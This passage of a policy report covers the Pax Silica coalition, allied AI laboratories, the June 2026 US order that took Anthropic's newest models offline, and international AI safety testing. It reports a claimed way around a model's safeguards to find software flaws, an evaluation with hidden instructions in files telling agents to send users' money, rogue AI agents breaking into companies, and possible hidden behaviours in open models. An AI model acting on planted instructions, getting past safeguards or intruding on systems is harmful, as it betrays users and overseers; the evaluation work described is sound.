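The Panama project is the most detailed plan the coalition has published. Software would collect cargo manifests, security filings and other shipping records, and AI would check them for inconsistencies. A second check would compare a shipment's declared contents with X-ray images and photographs. If a crate declared as servers had the wrong density, for example, customs officers could inspect it.

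Shippers that passed these checks could join a register of trusted companies and use a customs "Fast Lane". Each step of the journey would go into a cryptographically signed record, so later alterations would be detectable. The US State Department wants to start in Panama and then extend the system to other partners. Its *Questions and Answers* (2026) confirms that the $50 million would have to cover both stages.

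The system could make it harder to mislabel goods or hide their origin. It would do less to prevent diversion after delivery, as in the alleged smuggling case involving dummy servers, because the planned record ends at the destination port. In the longer term, the department aims to track goods to their final use, but this would require data centres to cooperate as well as customs offices.

Bureaucracy Times raises two unresolved questions about control: who could see companies' commercial data, and how a firm could correct an error that kept it off the trusted register. A slow customs process could be costly for a small supplier even if no official banned its goods.

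### Earlier groupings

In 2022 the United States proposed talks on chip supply, later known as Chip 4, with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Officials held preliminary meetings that year and in 2023, partly about giving one another early warning of shortages. The group never became a formal organisation. South Korea was wary because China was its largest chip customer and Samsung and SK Hynix had major factories there. Beijing also objected to Taiwan's participation. Pax Silica reduces both problems by covering many subjects besides chips and by not including Taiwan as a signatory.

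The Minerals Security Partnership, also launched in 2022, brought together the United States, the EU and other partners to find investors for mines and refineries. It depended on members' lenders and private companies. It had no authority over prices, so a new refinery could struggle to find investors if Chinese producers were likely to undercut it. NE Global described the partnership as still active when Pax Silica began, but in February 2026 the United States announced a successor, the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement.

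Pax Silica is new mainly because it puts minerals, energy, chips, data centres and transport into one initiative. This lets countries trade different strengths, so Australia can offer minerals, and the UAE money and energy, in return for better access to AI. The UAE, India and Singapore had objected to being treated as second-class partners under the Diffusion Rule, according to the Atlantic Council. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reported that Helberg also wanted a group that could act faster than the G7 or G20. Small groups of members can start a project without waiting for the rest.

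The breadth also has disadvantages. Helberg's staff have to pursue projects in half a dozen industries on a modest budget, and members may sign for very different reasons. The Atlantic Council adds that foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia in a related US programme for exporting AI systems. If so, partners can buy the American systems but not help supply them, which weakens the offer of a shared supply chain.

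### Chips and data centres in the Gulf

The largest Gulf deals are separate from Pax Silica and began before it. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that could power about 3.6 million Nvidia H200s. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the government, is building the first gigawatt with OpenAI and other partners. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with about a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

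Actual approvals have been smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. If a GB300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, each company's allowance equals about 80,000 H100s, well above the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap for an entire middle-tier country. Saudi Arabia was not on The National's list of Pax Silica members in June 2026, so membership does not seem to be required for such a deal. In December 2025 Qatar's state-backed AI company and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for data centres and related infrastructure.

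Under these arrangements, American companies get electricity and capital, while the Gulf states get advanced computing and an industry that could outlast their oil income. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home.

The United States attached security and reporting requirements to the November 2025 approvals. American companies would also operate much of the planned UAE capacity and could screen customers themselves. In February 2026, G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The system would use cryptographic tracking instead of occasional audits.

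Continuous tracking should make it difficult to move chips to China secretly. Misuse inside the data centre is harder to prevent, because a chip can remain in Abu Dhabi while a Chinese company rents it through an intermediary or the local government uses it for surveillance. G42's system would also need outside verification, since the company has an interest in the result. War is another risk, as tracking would not protect a data centre from attack. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped during the 2026 conflict with Iran, Sky News Arabia reported.

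### Choosing members by capability or by political system

Helberg rejects what he calls a "purity test" for members. If the United States excluded every country that had done business with China, he argued, it would "quickly run out of friends". He proposes instead to trust partners but verify that they meet strict standards, which he did not describe in detail.

Including the Gulf states makes sense for a coalition mainly concerned with supply, because a country does not need to be a democracy to provide minerals or electricity for data centres. It may also help Washington control leaks, because Washington can demand safeguards in return for chips. Democracies are not always closely aligned, as India's hedging and the Dutch dispute over chipmaking machines show.

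Political systems matter more once a country has large amounts of compute. An autocratic government could use advanced AI to monitor its critics, and it would face fewer independent courts and journalists able to expose the abuse. Amodei's proposed coalition would therefore admit non-democracies only after they met its standards. Pax Silica admitted Qatar a month after its launch, and neither of its declarations mentions democracy or human rights.

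Supporters of the Gulf deals often warn that the region would otherwise turn to China, which is credible for telecoms equipment and investment but less so for AI chips. Bhandari argues that export controls have left Chinese companies struggling to meet demand at home, so they have few chips to export. This lets the United States ask more of Gulf buyers, including limits on surveillance. Its leverage would shrink if Chinese chip production caught up, or if the Gulf states already had all the chips they needed.

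A coalition could also set different conditions for different goods. Helberg hinted at this when he said minerals were much less sensitive than chip manufacturing. Any reliable country might join a mining or shipping project, while only those with strong legal protections could host the largest AI systems. But this would sort partners into tiers, as the Diffusion Rule did.

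## What do allied laboratories add, and can allies count on American models?

Pax Silica's members have agreed to try to give trusted partners access to frontier models, and outside China nearly all of those models belong to American companies. Laboratories in allied countries contribute research, skilled people and useful smaller models, but none of the independent ones matches the American leaders. Most allied governments and businesses therefore rely on models that the US government can cut off. Access can end quickly, as it did in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models worldwide.

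### Laboratories in allied countries

Google DeepMind in London is by far the strongest of these laboratories. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its research group Google Brain in 2023. The combined laboratory develops Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. DeepMind also helped build Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for security flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey report that in July 2025 Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in time for developers to fix it. Until then, only attackers had known about the flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski still conclude that Britain hosts no frontier laboratory, because DeepMind belongs to the American company Alphabet and its best models are American products.

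Former DeepMind and Meta employees founded Mistral, Europe's leading independent developer, in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, valuing the company at €11.7 billion. Anthropic raised nearly five times that valuation in a single funding round the following May. Mistral now also runs data centres and hosts other companies' models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes this as France's most important contribution, but notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

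Cohere, based in Toronto, sells models that businesses and governments can run on their own computers. Investors valued it at $6.8 billion in August 2025. One of its founders, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Llion Jones, another co-author, co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo.

Japan's largest joint effort is Noetra, which has 44 investors and works with Sony, SoftBank, Honda and others. It plans to develop models for robots, factories and transport. According to Brookings, it aims to have a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030. South Korea's government is running a competition to develop national models. The teams it chose in 2025 included LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

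Israel contributes more in engineering than in frontier models. AI21 Labs of Tel Aviv developed the Jamba language models and published some with open weights. Nvidia's business in networking equipment, which links thousands of chips into one cluster, grew out of Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in 2020. Safe Superintelligence, an American company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released a product.

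### How large the gap is

| | Allied example | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models in 2025 | 8 from South Korea | 59 |
| AI chips | 27,500 planned for Noetra; about 100,000 for an EU "gigafactory" | About 550,000 at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 |
| Electricity | 5 megawatts for Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer | 130 to 180 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 chips |
| Money | Up to €30 billion for all the EU gigafactories, mostly private | Over $700 billion in capital spending by five companies in 2026 |

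The figures come from Brookings and from Woodward and Rogoyski. They allow only a rough comparison, because some describe plans and others existing equipment, and a count of notable models doesn't measure how good the models are. The gap in quality is larger, since all 50 top-ranked models in a CNAS index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite come from the United States or China.

Catching up would be expensive because the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a run costs $1 billion in 2027 and this trend continues, one in 2029 will cost about $12 billion. Following a few years behind is much cheaper. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that takes $100 million of compute to train today would take about $12.5 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. An ally can probably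 afford last year's capabilities, but staying level with the leaders would require spending several times more each year than the year before.

Allies are closer to the United States in talent, as the careers of Gomez, Jones and Mistral's founders suggest. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford University figures quoted by Woodward and Rogoyski. That could leave more of them for allied laboratories. But researchers tend to move to countries with the best computing facilities, so an ally that trains good people may lose them if it cannot offer enough chips.

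### Which governments have power over a laboratory?

A laboratory must obey the law of the country where it operates. Other governments may also have power over it through its owner or its suppliers.

| Laboratory | Main location | Owner | AI chips | Governments with power over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | Alphabet (US) | Google's own, mostly made in Taiwan | UK and US |
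| Mistral | France | Independent French company | Nvidia | France and the EU; US through chips |
| Cohere | Canada | Independent Canadian company | American-designed | Canada; US through chips |
| Noetra | Japan | Mainly Japanese investors | Nvidia | Japan; US through chips |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | LG (South Korea) | Nvidia | South Korea; US through chips |

The United States appears in every row, but it has more power in some than in others. If it stopped licensing chip exports to France, Mistral could keep using the chips it had already installed and would fall behind gradually. If it ordered an American company to stop serving French customers, they could lose access to the company's models within hours. Independent laboratories therefore offer their customers some protection even when they depend on American hardware.

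### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to a smaller group of users.

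The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Businesses that used the new models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to the models' supplier.

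The department used an "is-informed" letter, a direct notice to one company like the one that restricted Nvidia's H20. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed a warning to senior officials from another American company. The company said researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the model to discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

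Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic admitted that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and argued that applying a general standard of recalling models over such narrow weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases.

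The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders cannot check the government's account either, because the letter is not public. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, cites reports that White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem. Tech Policy Press reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive research. It also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

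### "Trusted partners" and the return of the models

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first for a small group, while ordinary customers still had access to neither model.

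An electricity company in Texas could therefore qualify as a trusted partner, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that one in Denmark or Japan could. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else.

International access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July with tighter safeguards, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls without ever explaining them. The Center for Data Innovation calls the outcome a negotiated settlement and notes that it set no public standard for when the government would withdraw a model or allow its return.

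The use of trusted partners has spread beyond Anthropic. Also on 26 June, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its newest models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for companies and officials to work together before a release. Tech Policy Press argues that the United States now has a licensing system for AI models in practice, though Congress has not created one.

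### What the episode showed about legal power

The Commerce Department cited two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using the second power to restrict every foreigner.

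The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, which contradicted BIS's earlier advice on remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still considered the legal authority plausible but found the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The controls ended before the courts had much time to test them.

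The episode is therefore better evidence of practical power than of legal power. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. Other American developers would probably do the same, since defying an export control can bring criminal penalties. If the Commerce Department sent Google a letter with the same terms, many of DeepMind's researchers in London could lose access to models they helped develop.

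The department could try this again. In November 2026 BIS abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's control on AI models, but the June letter had not relied on that control. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the improvisation to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it follows a clear and fair process set out in law.

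### What it showed about trust

Allies lost access because the order covered all foreigners and Anthropic couldn't separate them from Americans. No evidence suggests that the United States meant to punish its allies. But a French hospital or a Korean bank would have faced the same interruption if Washington had been trying to pressure its government. Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

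Competitors saw an opportunity in the shutdown. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed a day later with a model based on one from Alibaba, and Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare, an American website on law and security, says all three announcements were responses to the order. The order may have influenced their timing and marketing, but the models must already have been in development.

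It is harder to tell how many customers left. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, but the public evidence is mostly statements rather than lost sales. Investors still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November, so they evidently did not expect the episode to ruin its business. A government choosing software for its tax office or power grid may be more cautious than an investor, because it must plan even for failures it thinks unlikely.

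The episode is awkward for Amodei's proposed coalition. In June the United States decided alone, without first exempting any ally, and Amodei's own company could not keep serving its foreign customers. An ally asked to give up sales to China in return for access to American AI would now have good reason to ask for a written guarantee of that access.

### The allies' options

The table lists several ways allies can reduce this dependence, with rough cost estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski, Brookings and, for the last row, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge.

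| Option | Cost | Feasibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to American models | Mostly diplomatic effort | Possible if Washington agrees | Washington could break its promise |
| Running models on home soil | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Within reach of most allies | The models may be older or weaker |
| Open-weight models | Free to download; a few million dollars to adapt one | Available now | Needs hardware, and future models may not be free |
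| Pooled regional development | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | Difficult | Slow, and still dependent on American chips |
| A joint project with the United States | Hundreds of billions of dollars for one leading cluster | Very difficult | The United States would probably control it |

**Guaranteed access.** Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate for access to AI as they do for energy and defence supplies. The United States would publish its reasons for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt certain users and offer allies some remedy if it cut them off. It could start by adding allied cyber agencies and hospitals to its list of trusted partners. Guaranteed access would cost little and is the only option that gives allies the best models soon.

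But allies have doubted such promises before. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe still built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Allies could make an American promise more credible by linking it to goods that America needs from them, such as ASML's machines. Woodward and Rogoyski favour using such strengths in negotiations, while Brookings warns that treating them as instruments of pressure would invite a confrontation. Delaying deliveries of lithography machines would also be a slow response, because it takes months to affect chip production, while an AI company can cut off a customer in an afternoon.

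**Running models on home soil.** Most of the work of using AI is inference, which means running a model that someone has already trained. A country can do this in data centres under its own control, with an open-weight model or a copy that a developer has licensed to it. Sensitive data then stays in the country. (Anthropic required 30 days' storage of customer data for Fable 5, so that it could investigate attempts to evade the safeguards.)

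The hardware to run Kimi K3 is affordable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, so 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million at the same rate. A government with $100 million could buy 31 to 52 such systems, before paying for electricity and staff. Whether that is enough depends on how many people use the model at once.

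Britain has mostly chosen this approach. It has committed £2 billion to increase its public computing power twentyfold by 2030 and put £500 million into a unit that invests in British AI companies. A group of British firms has been training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI. None of this would replace a leading American model, but it could keep essential services running during an interruption like the one in June. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Organisations should practise switching to it, since an untested backup may not work.

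Allies can also use open-weight models, which neither Washington nor Beijing can remotely delete once a country has downloaded them. Many of the best are Chinese. These lag behind the leading American models but are good enough for much everyday work, including many cyberdefence tasks such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code.

Open models have other risks. Users can remove a model's safeguards, and a foreign developer may have trained it to behave in ways that are hard to detect. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, and the United States might object to its allies using Chinese ones. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others published a joint defence of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Both companies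 sell closed models and would gain from such restrictions, just as Nvidia gains when more people run models on their own chips.

A country that relies on open models should keep its own copies, because the website hosting them can disappear as suddenly as an American service.

### Could the middle powers build something together?

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool the most expensive parts of AI development, such as large training runs and data centres, while each country decides how to use the results. It calls this "modular sovereignty". The members would still buy American technology but would have enough of their own to avoid depending on it completely.

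The plan focuses on physical AI, meaning AI for robots, factories, transport and similar systems. American companies are less dominant there, and the members have useful machinery and data. China is a strong competitor and accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends focusing on hospitals, railways, power grids and other systems where buyers care who controls the technology, rather than competing on price.

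Money is the biggest obstacle. The plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Brookings suggests using government purchasing to attract private investment. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Committing 1 per cent of that to shared AI projects would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory programme. But they could redirect only spending that has some use for AI, and trade rules limit how far they can favour particular suppliers.

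Europe has both a good and a bad precedent for joint technology projects. Airbus, the aircraft maker, succeeded because it was a company with money, customers and responsibility for its products. Gaia-X, a shared cloud computing project, had little capital and no single organisation responsible for delivering a product. It never produced a serious rival to the American cloud companies.

A joint programme could also annoy Washington. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling partners that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could cover an independent allied project. The State Department would not comment, and Reuters could not establish whether officials would send the letter.

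The EU's first gigafactories would open in about mid-2028 at the earliest, and Noetra's planned cluster depends on Nvidia's Rubin chips. Pooled development might give allies more bargaining power in the 2030s. For the next few years, local data centres and stored open models offer much more protection for the money. Only an agreement with Washington can give allies access to the newest American models.

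### Belfield's allied project

Allies could instead join the United States in building frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, Google and Anthropic. The members would begin with a pilot project:

1. They would agree on funding and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before it went into production.
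2. They would build a large cluster, train a frontier model on it and give members access.
3. If the pilot worked, they would repeat the process with a larger cluster every year or two.
4. Eventually the partnership could absorb most private and national frontier projects, because chipmakers would sell it their best chips first, or even exclusively.

Belfield compares this with the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads that programme, one main company builds the aircraft, and partner countries contribute money and parts. Each partner's tier affects how much technology it receives, which contracts it can bid for and how soon it gets the aircraft.

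Belfield does not settle what share of the AI project each government or company would own. Members could decide unanimously, by majority or with votes weighted by their contributions, but he expects the US government to reject any system in which others could block or outvote it. It would probably make the decisions after consulting the other members. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies.

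Members could send requests to the finished model on a central system, as Anthropic's customers do, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could receive copies. Central access makes theft harder but would leave allies exposed to another order like the one in June. Local copies would protect them better, although inspectors would have to make sure nobody copied the model further or retrained it for dangerous purposes.

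Belfield ranks this project above a purely private or purely American one on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to a debate rather than an answer.

His argument about cost has weakened since he made it in September 2024. He thought a leading cluster might require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, a huge gamble for any company, so allies could help by sharing the expense. Five American companies now plan to invest that much in a single year. The United States needs allied money less than it seemed to then, but it still needs allied chips and chipmaking machines.

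### Why companies and smaller states might refuse

Companies that can already pay for their own clusters would have little reason to give them up. A partnership that received the best chips first could turn OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from independent competitors into contractors, and their investors would expect compensation. Belfield thinks nationalising the big AI companies would cost trillions of dollars, so he prefers a partnership that lets them profit. But selling chips exclusively to the partnership would deny the companies their main way of competing outside it.

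The security rules could also drive people away. Protecting a model from foreign intelligence services might require staff to pass background checks, get permission to travel, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Many government facilities employ only citizens. American AI companies employ many foreigners, so a similar rule could exclude some of their best researchers. Belfield himself expects such measures to slow research.

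Smaller states would be helping to pay for a cluster they did not control. They could threaten to leave, but the cluster would stay in the United States. Britain and Canada had a similar experience in the Second World War. They contributed research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them access to the bomb afterwards.

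Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have a stronger position, because the project would continuously need their chips and machines. Belfield suggests that allies excluded from an American project could start their own, though he considers this a poor second choice. East Asian allies might not dare to try, because they depend on American protection against China.

Allies could ask for local copies of each model as a condition of joining, and also for a technical veto over new training runs. In the same paper, Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. This would stop the United States from training a new model without its partners' consent, but it would not guarantee them access to existing models. Washington would probably resist the veto, since Belfield expects it to reject even ordinary voting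 rights for its partners.

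## What would common safety rules among democracies require?

Under Belfield's joint project, Americans would make most safety decisions. Under Amodei's coalition, each government would make its own, but the rules would be compatible, so a company could satisfy every member with the same tests and safeguards. Governments would have to do five things, and so far they have made the most progress on testing.

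| Task | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on models and risks | Compute thresholds in EU, South Korean and some US state laws | A common threshold and list of risks |
| Testing models comparably | A network of institutes, three joint tests and one guide | Common methods for AI agents and safeguards, and a common pass mark |
| Sharing sensitive results | Cooperation between some institutes, and a general G7 promise | A published duty to share, with protection for secrets |
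| Acting on a bad result | EU power to withdraw a model; improvised US export controls | A rule linking one country's test to another's response |
| Checking compliance | Companies' own reports; inspections, if a government allows them | Reliable proof of what a chip has computed |

### Binding rules and voluntary promises

The EU has the strictest rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

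No US federal law requires developers to test frontier models. President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration relies on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give their models to CAISI, the US government's testing centre, before release (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

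Some American states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law. Neither state requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

| | Compute threshold | Main duties for frontier developers | Maximum penalty |
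|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of world sales or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP | Manage risks and report on them | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |
| Japan | None | Cooperate with government policy | None |
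| United Kingdom | None | None by law; voluntary testing | None |

For a developer with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The compute thresholds differ less than they seem to. Training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so developers need only about 20 months to get from Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to California's 10^26.

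A common threshold would still leave gaps. Ansari notes that a developer can obtain a stronger model without declaring a larger training run by fine-tuning an existing model, distilling a bigger one, enlarging a model after its first training, or letting it use more compute when it answers. All the main regimes also rely on the developer's own report of how much compute it used.

### The AI opportunity declaration

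Thirty-five countries signed a declaration with a very different emphasis at a Pax Silica meeting in Washington on 25 June 2026. Helberg, who leads the coalition, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published in full by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and cooperation on energy, minerals, chips and AI exports. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. MLex summarised it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the text doesn't mention strict regulation. Its commitments are worded as things the signatories "aim", "plan" or "seek" to do, so a country with demanding AI laws could sign it without changing them.

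Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported. The United States still signed the New Delhi Declaration that month, alongside the EU, China and Russia, according to MeriTalk. The declaration is non-binding, so the administration seems to object to obligations rather than to every international statement about AI.

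The US government will restrict a model when it sees a danger, but it does not want to share that decision with allies who hope for common rules. Two weeks before the 35 countries signed, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's newest models offline. At the signing, Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models and said it protected America's partners from attack.

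### The network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not a member. The UK coordinates the network this year. The network publishes advice and runs joint tests, but it has no authority over developers.

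Its first joint test ran one model through two testing platforms so members could see how their methods affected the results, according to Singapore AISI. The third and largest test covered AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. All ten members except the United States took part.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set out the design in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The organisers assembled 158 tasks in English, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them into eight other languages, from French to Telugu. They gave the agents simulated tools, so that an agent could try to send money or read a file without doing any real harm. There were three kinds of task:

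- A user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- A user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to ignore the hidden instruction, and it failed if it refused to do the innocent task.
- A user made an innocent request that was vague or unexpectedly risky, such as posting messages from a file in which one contained a password. The agent could pass by leaving out the password or asking what the user wanted.

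Human reviewers marked each attempt, and two other AI models marked it separately. The agents did badly. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the larger one, a closed model, passed about 57 per cent of tasks in its best language, and the smaller, open-weight one about 35 per cent. The best results in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations were around 99 per cent, though the models and questions were different.

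The finding about the markers may matter more for common rules. The two AI markers disagreed with the humans on about 23 and 28 per cent of attempts, and in most languages they were too lenient. If every error favoured the agent, one that really passed 40 per cent of tasks could score 63 per cent with the better marker. With 158 tasks, chance alone also gives a measured pass rate of 50 per cent a margin of error of about eight percentage points. So two institutes could test the same agent honestly and put it on opposite sides of a legal limit.

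Britain led a second part, which tested hacking skills. Faults in the test machines showed up in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that agents failed, so a low score could mean either that a model was harmless or that the test was broken. The organisers said from the start that they were studying methods rather than judging the models, and the exercise was useful for that purpose.

The network finished its first guide for testers in July 2026. That guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends scoring every model's answers by the same criteria, but allows different prompts when testers want to find the most each model can do. It covers automated tests of models, mostly multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but not agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, or the interpretation of results. It leaves out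 most of what a government would need to know before blocking a release. Members plan to work on agents next.

The American institute, CAISI, may be the weakest. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In August, weeks after CAISI and its British counterpart published their Kimi K3 assessment, Congress began asking why CAISI no longer released its reports. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff now also report informally to the White House. Critics fear political interference, while others think closer ties to the president could bring more money and influence.

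NIST (2026), the centre's parent agency, wrote that the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement. The other members presumably advocate for their own interests too, but none has frontier developers to protect on the American scale.

### Sharing dangerous results

A good test report has enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the work, but people may learn how to make weapons from a report on a model's ability to make them. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and methods while withholding details of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tests and of new ways around safeguards. This is sensible for public reports, but it doesn't settle what governments should tell one another in confidence, and the network has published no rule for that.

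Testers also need access to the model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The British institute said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

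Washington dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story in The Straits Times. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Even Britain, with the best-funded institute and a close alliance with the United States, depends on voluntary agreements that one request from the White House could interrupt, and Kenya or Japan would probably not get more secure access.

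### What the G7 agreed at Evian

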